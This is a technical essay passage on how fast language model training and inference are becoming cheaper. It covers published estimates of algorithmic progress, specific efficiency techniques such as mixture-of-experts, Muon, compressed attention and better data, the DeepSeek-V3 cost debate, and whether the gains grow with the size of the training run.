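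Wrong figures for pretraining compute can also distort the rate. Nesov's first estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4 models was about four times his later one. If an analyst used the right figure for an old model but a figure four times too high for its successor two years later, the measured yearly gain would be half the true one. Anthropic has disclosed that outsiders had typically overestimated its compute, which is a reason to think that progress among the leading models has been faster than it looked.

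Tuning to benchmarks, by contrast, can make the estimate too high. Developers can train a model on material that closely resembles a popular test, which raises its score more than its usefulness. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing nine benchmarks on which large developers publish their results with ten on which they don't. Models appeared 0.12 units more able on the first group, equivalent to two or three months of progress at the frontier. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large, so this is weak evidence of tuning. Even if the whole 0.12 were spurious and had built up over three years, removing it would lower the main estimate only from 6 to about 4.6. This comparison can't detect tuning that affects both groups, such as a general focus on short questions with answers that are easy to check.

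### Which rate to believe

| Estimate | Models and measure | Yearly gain | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023, loss | about 3 | 1.5–64, after updating |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | benchmark scores, k from Llama families | 6 | 1–50 |
| Scher, 2025 | 2023–2025, benchmark scores | 16 (median) to 60 (weighted average) | own estimate 20, range 2–200 |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | judgement from all the evidence | 10 | 2–50 |

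The last row is a guess that Anson Ho, first author on both studies, made for Epoch AI in February 2026. It includes post-training. He gives an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 2 and 50, but he considers the evidence poor and says his number might change from one day to the next.

He nevertheless thinks it unlikely to be a coincidence that different approaches all give estimates of a several-fold gain each year. This agreement is some evidence, but the approaches are less independent than they look, because Scher and the 2025 study both relied on Epoch AI's compute figures. A simple comparison gives some separate support. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and scored far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. From this and other GPT models, Ho calculates a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

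A 10-fold gain in efficiency every year is hard to accept over longer periods. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer method would be about a million times more efficient. The two models don't look different enough for that. Ho suspects that better training data accounts for much of the measured gain, and that some methods save more on large runs than on small ones. If the second suspicion is right, no single rate could hold at every scale.

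The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. About 3 is a reasonable figure for pretraining loss up to 2023. For matching a recent model's benchmark scores by any available means, including distillation and better post-training, the evidence favours a figure nearer 10, but doesn't rule out 4 or 30. All of this work predates the loss curves Anthropic published in December 2026.

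### What three years would save

Suppose a training run costs $100 million, and another developer wants the same result three years later. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, the later run needs 1/27 of the compute and costs $3.7 million, which a company with modest funding could pay. If it falls by a factor of 10 each year, the later run needs 1/1,000 of the compute and costs $100,000, which a university department could pay.

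Computing power itself has also become cheaper. Under Moore's law, the traditional yardstick, chip performance doubles every two years, or grows about 1.4-fold a year. Figures in Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, imply a slightly higher rate. They find that the price of using AI has fallen 13-fold a year, which they describe as six times faster than the fall in the price of compute and 54 times faster than the historical fall in the price of electricity. They must be comparing compound rates, because dividing 13 by 54 would mean that electricity had become more expensive. The sixth root of 13 is about 1.5, so on their figures a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year as the year before.

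Three years at that rate cut the bill by a further factor of 3.4:

| Yearly compute efficiency gain | Cost after three years, chip prices unchanged | Cost if compute also gets 1.5 times cheaper each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $12.5 million | $3.7 million |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $1.1 million |
| 6 | $460,000 | $140,000 |
| 10 | $100,000 | $30,000 |
| 50 | $800 | $240 |

The rows for 2 and 50 show the ends of Ho's range. These rates differ by a factor of 25 after one year and more than 15,000 after three, because the gains multiply each year. A rate of 50 is hard to believe over the long run because, as the bottom row shows, it would put a three-year-old frontier model within a hobbyist's reach.

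The right-hand column assumes that the long-run trend in chip prices continues. That trend did not hold in the year to October 2026, when renting an H100 became more expensive. During such a period, nearly all of the saving has to come from better methods or newer chips. The table also covers only the final training run, not the follower's own experiments.

### The price of using a model

Claims about the falling cost of AI often refer to the price of getting answers from an existing model, rather than the computing power needed to train one. That price depends on the model's size, the number of tokens it writes per answer, the cost of the chips and the seller's profit. The cost of training affects it only indirectly.

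The cost of training a model and the cost of using it can move in opposite directions. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, a model with half of Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters could reach the same loss by training on about 3.65 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. Training would take 30% more compute, but each token the model generated afterwards would take half as much. That would be worthwhile for a developer with many customers. By contrast, the newer of the Qwen models in Scher's comparison was far cheaper to train but cost more to use, because its price per token was about the same and it generated many more tokens.

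Roodman and Bye tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in puzzles based on games. In January 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about 0.04 cents a question.

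When a level of performance first appears, its price falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until competitors arrive. Part of the early fall would then come from a shrinking profit margin rather than a reduction in the computing required. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that prices fell by 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the level of performance, with the fastest falls in the most recent year of its data.

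*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the overall price of a given benchmark score had fallen 5- to 10-fold a year. To separate the technical gain from other causes, it then looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies can offer, so competition holds profits down. After also removing the fall in hardware prices, it attributed about 3-fold a year to more efficient algorithms. This figure matches the 2024 estimate for pretraining, but it measures the efficiency of running models, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

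## Which techniques make training cheaper, and by how much?

Many changes combine to make training several times more efficient each year. Some reduce the number of operations, some get more operations per second out of the same chip, and some help the model learn more from each token. Developers tend to adopt several at once and rarely test them individually at full scale, so there are few good measurements of any single technique.

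### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the largest part of most layers with small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Ordinary models are called dense. A router scores the experts for each token and picks those with the highest scores. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, has 192 experts in most layers. Each token passes through eight of them, plus one that all tokens share. The model has about 375 billion parameters, of which about 24 billion are active for any one token.

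The same family includes a dense model with 32 billion parameters and a sparse one with 36 billion, of which 4.7 billion are active. The team trained both on the same 22 trillion tokens, which makes the comparison unusually direct. By the 6 × N × D rule, the dense model took 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP and the sparse one 6.1 × 10^23, about a seventh as much. At the end of pretraining, the sparse model scored 1.2 to 3.7 points lower than the dense one on four standard tests.

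A factor of seven overstates the saving, because the sparse model didn't quite match the dense one and also used a new kind of attention. The dense model also used more compute than it needed to reach its loss, since the team trained it on about 680 tokens per parameter, far more than the 20 or so that make the best use of training compute. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, a dense model with 114 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens would reach the same loss with a third of the compute, which would reduce the sparse model's saving to a factor of 2.3. That figure slightly understates the saving, because the team trained the sparse model even further past its own best balance of parameters and tokens. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post by someone who describes himself as no expert, gives a guess of a factor of 2 to 3, which is compatible with the K2-Horizon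 comparison.

The chips still have to hold all the parameters in memory, including those of experts that a given token doesn't use. Each token also has to be sent to the chips that hold its experts and back, and a poor router overloads some experts and leaves others idle.

Training can also become unstable. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes sudden jumps in loss that the developers traced to extreme values in the expert layers, which the routing seemed to make worse. Going back to an earlier saved copy of the model helped only for a while, so they chose experts using a slightly older version of the parameters. This adds about 20% to the running time, so the system does it only after a jump. The K2-Horizon team went back to an earlier copy 40 times while pretraining its largest model. Its smaller sparse model needed this only 5 times, compared with 13 for the dense model of similar size, so sparsity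 doesn't always make training less stable.

### Lower-precision arithmetic

Lower precision reduces the time each operation takes without changing the FLOP count. A chip can multiply 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers and has half as much data to move.

Training makes many tiny adjustments to a model's parameters, and a low-precision number format can round a small adjustment to zero. Developers therefore keep a precise master copy of the parameters, usually in 32 bits, and use the low-precision format just for the multiplications, or most of them. The K2-Horizon team did this with 16-bit multiplications. DeepSeek used 8 bits for most of the multiplications in its V3 model, and reported that in tests on smaller models the loss stayed within 0.25% of that of a 16-bit run.

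Halving the number of bits at best doubles the speed. The real gain is smaller because some of the work stays in a more precise format and chips still spend time waiting for data. Four bits would be the next step, but DeepSeek and Moonshot AI introduced 4-bit weights in V4 and Kimi K3 only after pretraining, mainly to make the finished models cheaper to run. Current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers, although DeepSeek thinks future chips could do the mixed multiplication a third more efficiently.

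### Compressed attention

A model stores a set of numbers for each token it processes and can use them when processing later tokens. In standard attention, it uses the numbers from all earlier tokens to process each new one, so doubling a text's length roughly quadruples the total attention computation.

DeepSeek's V4 models shorten this store using two alternating kinds of layer. One kind merges the entries of every four tokens into one, then uses only the most relevant merged entries for each new token (1,024 of them in V4-Pro, the larger model). The other kind merges the entries of every 128 tokens and uses all the merged entries, about 7,800 after a million tokens. Both kinds also keep the last 128 tokens in full to preserve the exact wording of recent text. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the storage that its predecessor V3.2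 needed, even though V4-Pro has more active parameters.

Moonshot instead replaced most of its standard attention. According to the model card for *Kimi K3*, 69 of the model's 93 layers use linear attention and 24 use a form of full attention. A linear layer keeps a running summary of fixed size, so its work per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains that Moonshot kept some layers with full attention because such a summary is less expressive than looking back at every word.

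These savings apply mostly to using a model rather than training it. V4's pretraining began with passages of about 4,000 tokens, and at that length attention is a small part of the work. Eliminating attention's computation entirely would have cut the total work of training Meta's Llama 2 models by at most a sixth. The savings grow with passage length. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model trained from scratch with sparse attention on passages of 64,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning on long tasks, where a model may write and read hundreds of thousands of tokens, also benefits much more than early pretraining.

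### Muon and other optimisers

The optimiser is the rule that turns calculated corrections into changes to the parameters. AdamW, the usual choice, gives each parameter its own step size based on its recent corrections. Muon treats the parameters of a layer as a matrix and adjusts them together.

A correction to a matrix usually pushes hard in a few directions and weakly in many others. Muon makes all these pushes roughly equal, so the model also learns from the weak ones. Calculating this exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it with repeated matrix multiplications. Each round changes the strength s of a push to

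a × s + b × s³ + c × s⁵

In V4, the first eight rounds bring the strengths close to 1, and the last two, with a = 2, b = −1.5 and c = 0.5, settle them at 1. These two rounds take a strength of 0.5 to 0.83 and then to 0.999, and leave a strength of 1 unchanged.

The extra arithmetic takes little time. In *IMU-1* (2026), an experiment with a small model, a variant of Muon added about 3% to the running time compared with AdamW. Estimates of the benefit vary more widely. Moonshot reported in 2025 that Muon reached the same loss as AdamW with about half the compute. Later that year, a Stanford team tuned AdamW and its rivals with equal care and found that the best rivals were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on very small models, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. The lower figures deserve more weight, because poor tuning of AdamW exaggerates the advantage of other optimisers.

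Muon may also help by keeping long runs stable. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens without any jumps in loss, using Muon with an added step that stops attention scores from growing too large. The K2-Horizon team stayed with AdamW.

Ordinary training settings also matter, and their effects are just as hard to determine. In small trials for K2-Horizon, halving the number of tokens processed between updates cut the training loss by 2.7% to 5.1%. On unseen text, the loss fell by 1.1% at one model size and 0.4% at another, but rose slightly at a third.

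### Keeping the chips busy

Much engineering work goes into reducing the time chips spend waiting. FlashAttention, for example, calculates attention in blocks small enough to fit in a chip's fastest memory. The result is mathematically the same, but the chip moves far less data, and some training setups ran three times faster. For its V4 models, DeepSeek splits the experts into groups, so a chip can work on one group while data for the next is still arriving. Compared with strong existing software, this made ordinary use of the models 1.5 to 1.73 times faster, and the small batches common in reinforcement learning up to 1.96 times faster.

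Chips can run far below their peak speed even in small systems. The training run for IMU-1 used a single machine with eight chips and reached only 26% to 36% of that peak.

Work to improve chip utilisation often doesn't show up in the statistics. Suppose a developer uses 60% of its chips' peak speed, then buys more chips, and the extra traffic between them lowers the figure to 40%. If its engineers get back to 60%, training is 1.5 times cheaper than it would otherwise have been, but utilisation is no higher than before the purchase. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* uses this example to question a claim by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that better methods improve efficiency about fourfold a year. If Amodei's figure includes such recoveries, anyone who multiplies it by the growth in chips counts part of the gain twice.

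### Better data

Filtering removes duplicates, spam and badly extracted web pages, and often uses a small model to pick out the text most likely to improve the larger one. Mixing sets the proportions of web pages, code, mathematics and other material. Models can also generate synthetic text, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems or clearer versions of existing pages. All three techniques are meant to let a model reach the same ability with fewer tokens (a smaller D in the compute formula).

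Synthetic text has become a major part of training data. The K2-Horizon team produced about 10 trillion tokens of it and trained four of its models on a shared collection of 22 trillion tokens. A model with 30 billion active parameters would need about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to generate 10 trillion tokens, more than a quarter of the compute used to pretrain the largest K2-Horizon model. That model's pretraining figure excludes the compute used to generate the text, though a developer can reuse the text for many models.

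Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress. His best example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which he considers almost identical to Llama 2 in architecture and training setup but vastly better on tests. He also points to the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI, each with revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from large AI developers. He admits he offers no detailed evidence, and proposes testing his claim by training old and new model designs on both old and new data with the same compute.

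*pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, combined seven public training recipes, one for each year from 2019 to 2025, with seven public text collections from the same years. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. It scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice. At a budget of 10^19 FLOP, newer data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12 over the six years, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

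Changing both the recipe and the data produced a measured gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. If the two gains were independent, they would multiply to 44-fold. They therefore overlap heavily in terms of compute, and a developer who already has one gets much less from the other. The experimenters concluded that the gains hardly interact, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explained 88% of the variation in test scores, but effects that add in test scores don't necessarily multiply in compute.

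The runs were also tiny. DeepSeek-V3 used about 330,000 times as much compute as the largest of them. The experimenters point out that careful filtering matters more for a small model, which has little capacity to spare for useless text, than for a large one, which would run out of filtered text and have to repeat it. They add that newer recipes may also do more at large scale, where much of their value comes from keeping training stable.

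Which data is better also depends on the test. One of the collections, the Pile, includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, and it did worse in the experiment than the much smaller collection from 2019. The tests mostly measured knowledge of ordinary English web text, so a programming test might well have ranked the collections differently. Millidge's comparison has the same problem, since he describes Qwen3's training data as targeting the skills that benchmarks measure.

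His argument fits some estimates of progress better than others. Ho and colleagues' figure of about threefold a year is based on how well models predict Wikipedia articles and similar text. Training on worked mathematics solutions does little to improve that, so better data probably explains only part of the figure. Better data more naturally explains the faster rates based on benchmark scores. Writing for Epoch AI, Anson Ho finds the case for synthetic data the most persuasive part of the argument. He points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain well. But he also notes that some studies tried to exclude models trained on synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

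The history of GPT-2 gives a rough idea of how all these gains combine. According to Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. His own small model, nanochat, matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after $73 of training, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers this breakdown, which its author calls only plausible:

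| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning methods | 5 |
| Better use of the chips | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |
| All together | 600 |

### Training models to reason

Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to teach models to work through a problem before answering. The model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a computer can check, and training makes it more likely to repeat the steps that led to correct answers. The model learns to split problems into parts, check its work and try another approach when one fails.

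Ho and Berg estimate that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on some mathematics and science tests. A developer gets this gain only once, when it moves from ordinary to reasoning models, so it isn't a yearly rate.

The gain also varies by task. DeepSeek's smaller V4 model, V4-Flash, does about as well as V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when given more time to think, but it does worse on tests of knowledge because thinking longer can't supply facts the model never learned. Before post-training, it scored 30% on a test of short factual questions, compared with 55% for V4-Pro. To limit the cost of using its models, DeepSeek penalises long answers during reinforcement learning, with different limits for the faster and slower modes.

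Even here, the method is hard to separate from the data. Millidge counts reinforcement learning with checkable answers as one of the few big algorithmic advances of recent years, but he thinks it became possible partly because better data had made models good enough to solve some of the problems by chance, since a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. DeepSeek says the post-training of V4.1-Flash involved no new algorithms, and that all the substantive changes were in how it produced tasks, data and practice environments.

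### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and published enough detail for outsiders to check its cost calculation. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The whole run took 2.79 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips that Nvidia made to comply with American export rules. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million.

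The compute follows from the usual rule:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Dividing the total computation by the reported 2.79 million chip-hours gives about 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip. This is 33% of the H800's peak speed with 16-bit numbers and 17% of its peak with 8-bit numbers. Both percentages are quite ordinary, so the reported hours are believable, and there is no sign in the figures that DeepSeek hid a larger run.

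Nearly all of V3's saving in computation over Meta's Llama 3.1 came from having fewer active parameters. Llama 3.1, released five months earlier, is a dense model with 405 billion parameters. Training it on 15.6 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than eleven times as much as V3, though the two models were trained on similar amounts of text. The 8-bit arithmetic contributed less than it might seem, since a well-run 16-bit system could have reached the same effective speed. It may still have helped DeepSeek make up for the slow connections between chips, which especially hinder a model that keeps sending tokens to experts on other chips.

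The $5.6 million reported for training DeepSeek's V3 leaves out earlier research, salaries, data and the cost of buying the chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, which would cost about $61 million at an assumed $30,000 each, eleven times the reported figure. DeepSeek stated in its report that the figure excluded research and test runs, but many people took it as the full price of building a leading model, and in January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day.

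Critics argued that the real investment was far larger. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on chips, though it would have used most of those chips for other work. Amodei accepted that V3 contained real innovations but thought it fit an existing trend of falling costs. He said it performed nearly as well as American models seven to ten months older, one of which, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

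DeepSeek's defenders could reply that the company had described the figure correctly, and that the published weights let anyone test the result. The two sides were mostly talking about different costs. A team that already had DeepSeek's methods, software and data could have repeated the run for about $6 million, but acquiring them had cost DeepSeek much more. If its experiments used 0.2 to 3 times the compute of the final run, the range Cottier and colleagues assumed for older models, the experiments and final run together would have cost $7 million to $22 million, excluding salaries.

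### The efficient models of 2026

Several later models have enough published data for the same estimate. The table calculates pretraining compute with the 6 × N × D rule and converts it to dollars using V3's effective speed and a rate of $2 an hour. Moonshot's Kimi K2 is from 2025, and the models below it are from 2026. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from the South Korean company SK Telecom.

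| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | $5.6 million |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | $5.1 million |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 8.2 trillion | 1.6 × 10^24 | $2.8 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | $4.2 million |
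| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | $16 million |
| K2-Horizon, largest model | 375 billion | 24 billion | 15.1 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 | $3.6 million |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 | $7.3 million |

All of these took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. The costs exclude post-training and research, and they are rough because the developers used different chips and number formats.

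Cutting active parameters doesn't always reduce training compute by much. V4-Flash has about a third as many active parameters as V3.2, which DeepSeek built on V3, and its base model scored higher than V3.2's on 17 of 24 tests. But DeepSeek trained it on more than twice as much text as V3, so its pretraining took only about a quarter less compute than V3's. DeepSeek used most of the efficiency gain to make the model cheaper to use.

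V4.1-Flash shows a larger saving within a few months. DeepSeek reports that the V4.1-Flash base model roughly matches V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding, and does 5% to 10% better on tests the developers had held back. The model activates only 8 billion parameters while reading a prompt, but it uses all 16 billion in training because it has to predict every token. Counting all 16 billion, V4-Pro took 2.2 times as much compute to train as V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek credits both better training data and the new design.

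Some efficient models don't rely on the newest methods. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained with AdamW and 16-bit multiplications, yet in its developers' own tests it came first or second on most coding and agent benchmarks among five open-weight models from around the same time. A.X K2 was trained on fewer tokens than its predecessor, and its developers attribute its results to a better mixture of data.

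Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports an efficiency gain of about 2.5 times over Kimi K2, released twelve months earlier, from the new architecture, training methods and data combined. This is close to the threefold yearly rate for pretraining and far below the tenfold rate that Ho prefers once post-training is included. Moonshot didn't use the gain to make a cheaper model. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, more than three times as many as K2, so even training it on the same amount of text would have taken more than three times as much compute.

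## Do efficiency gains depend on the size of the training run?

Moonshot's estimate that Kimi K3 was 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 may not hold for runs of every size. If a new method improves efficiency more in larger runs, a large developer benefits more from it than a small one. Some of the progress that researchers credit to better methods would then come from buying more chips.

For a given method, the part of the loss that training can remove falls roughly as a power of compute:

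L − E = a / C^b

E is again the loss that remains however long the training. On a chart with logarithmic scales, the loss above E falls in a straight line as compute increases, and b sets how steep the line is. A new method can shift the line sideways, so that every run needs, say, half as much compute as before. It can also make the line steeper, so that the efficiency gain grows with the size of the run. If b rises from b₁ to b₂, the gain is proportional to C^(b₂/b₁ − 1), where C is the compute spent with the new method.

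Suppose two new methods each match the old one with half the compute in a run of 10^18 FLOP. The first leaves b at 0.05 and the second raises it to 0.06.

| Compute spent with the new method | Gain, same slope | Gain, steeper slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | 2 | 2 |
| 10^20 FLOP | 2 | 5 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 2 | 13 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 32 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 80 |

A researcher who tested both methods only at 10^18 FLOP could not tell them apart.

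### Removing one component at a time

The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implied that, by 2023, better methods had improved language models as much as using about 22,000 times more compute would have. Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, looked for the inventions behind that gain. They began with the Transformer, an attention-based network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all large language models now use.

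The team trained a modern Transformer with just 3.6 million parameters, then swapped one component at a time for an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. A model with that loss predicts text very poorly, typically giving the right token a probability of about 0.5%.

| Newer component | Gain over the older one |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's computation instead of after it | 1.87 |
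| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sine-wave codes for each token's position | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU, the function applied inside each layer | 1.17 |
| A simpler way of rescaling (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| Newer schedules for the size of the updates | under 1.05 |

The combined gain is smaller than the product of the separate gains. When the team put four old components back at once, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, although multiplying the separate results gives 3.55. From pre-Transformer networks to the modern design, the separate gains multiply to a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. The likely reason is that an old component fits badly with the newer ones around it, so removing a single modern part makes that part look more important than it was. Multiplying the savings reported in separate papers therefore overstates the total.

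For changes they could not test at this size, the researchers used efficiency gains from other studies, with factors of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied by the measured 7.9, these give a total of about 76, which is roughly 290 times smaller than 22,000.

### From LSTMs to Transformers

Before 2017, many of the best language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size summary of what it has read, whereas a Transformer can look back at every earlier token. Gundlach and colleagues trained a series of each on the same web text and fitted a curve to each series. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and the largest Transformer had 29 million.

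The exponent b was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. As loss falls, the compute gap between the two widens from 7.9 times to 29 times. By the formula above, every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies the gap by about 2.4. An older Transformer, with the four components reverted, had an exponent of 0.089. Nearly all of the increase in the exponent came from the switch to the Transformer, while the later refinements mostly cut compute by a similar factor at every scale.

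### From Kaplan's proportions to Chinchilla's

The other change whose gains grow with scale was to how developers divide compute between model size and training data, not to the network itself. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra compute for a larger model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training tokens only as C^0.27, where C is compute. DeepMind researchers concluded in their 2022 Chinchilla work that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. For a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the older advice gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a model of 10 billion parameters on 208 billion tokens.

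Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain without training any models. They assumed the Chinchilla law holds, found the loss that Kaplan's proportions would give, and worked out the smallest training run that could reach the same loss. They used DeepMind's original constants. The last column of the table shows the same calculation with Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants.

| Training compute | Gain, original constants | Gain, corrected constants |
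|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 18 | 8 |

Either way, the mistake wasted a great deal of compute in large runs but almost none in small ones. Only a series of expensive runs could reveal it, which helps explain why it went uncorrected for two years.

### Adding up the gains

To compare their results with the 22,000, the researchers extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a large training run in 2023.

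| Change | Gain | Share of the total, in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's proportions to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

A 3,360-fold gain amounts to 11.7 doublings of efficiency, and the first two changes account for 88% of them. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, better tokenisation, many small inventions or an error in the slopes might explain the gap. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930, and essays from early 2026 quote figures from that version.

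On this account, a steady yearly rate of progress can be partly an illusion. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a hypothetical case in which developers switch to Transformers in 2018 and then change only the size of their training runs. If the advantage of Transformers over LSTMs is ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, a study that compares models by date will show a tenfold improvement in methods over those seven years, even though the methods stayed the same after the switch.

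The measured efficiency gain depends just as much on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers. The efficiency of these models rises by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays constant relative to ordinary Transformers, because the team assumes that the two kinds of Transformer always differ in efficiency by a factor of 2. A high growth rate relative to an old baseline therefore doesn't guarantee that today's methods are still improving.

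### How reliable are the curves?

According to Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI, the experiments used only 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP per run, and the LSTM runs used less than 10^17, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. The extrapolation is even longer for the LSTM. If a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP is more than a thousand times as efficient as an LSTM, an LSTM would need over 10^25 FLOP to match it, more than a hundred million times the compute of the largest LSTM run in the study.

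Over such a distance, a small error in the slope produces a very large error in the total. When the researchers changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they let the measured losses shift as well, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The statistical error of the fits is much smaller than 25%, so the main risk is that one kind of network had better settings than the other.

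The LSTM may well have been at a disadvantage. Researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time doing the same for LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that better tuning might narrow the gap. Their LSTM had a single layer, though a two-layer version did worse, and its training signal reached back only 32 tokens. But the texts in the experiments were just 128 tokens long, which limited how much the Transformer could benefit from its ability to look far back.

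Recurrent models can scale well. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained modernised LSTMs, called xLSTMs, with 80 million to 7 billion parameters on up to 2 trillion tokens. These reached a lower loss than Transformers for the same compute. This doesn't undermine the historical comparison, because the xLSTM is a recent invention, but it suggests that the plain LSTM gained less from scale because of particular weaknesses that researchers could fix without adopting the Transformer.

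Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol that also found a steeper slope for Transformers than for LSTMs. Since two independent comparisons agree, the gap likely does widen, but whether it reached 50 or 5,000 by 2023 remains very uncertain.

The study also leaves out much of what developers now work on. It gives data a fixed factor of 3 in its small-scale total, ends in 2023 and doesn't cover post-training. It also fits poorly with the recent progress Ho noted, which came without much growth in training compute. If most progress came from larger runs using methods that help more at larger scale, progress should have slowed during that period. Gains from better data and post-training don't have to depend on scale in the same way.

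### Gains that grow, hold steady or shrink

Gundlach and colleagues probably underestimate how much the gains from mixture-of-experts models depend on scale. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group and found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense models grows with compute. Their formula predicts a more than sevenfold efficiency gain at 10^22 FLOP when about 3% of the experts are active. For that design, the predicted gain rises by about a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute, far more slowly than the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows.

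To test the prediction, Tian and colleagues trained a sparse model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense one with 6.1 billion on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model reached a slightly lower loss with a seventh of the compute. The test was much larger than any run in the MIT study but, as in the K2-Horizon comparison, the dense model was trained on more text than was best for its size. Correcting for that reduces the saving to about fivefold. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, also cites an estimate of a 20-fold saving at only 10^20 FLOP. Both estimates imply that the gain grows with the size of the run, but they differ widely on how large it is.

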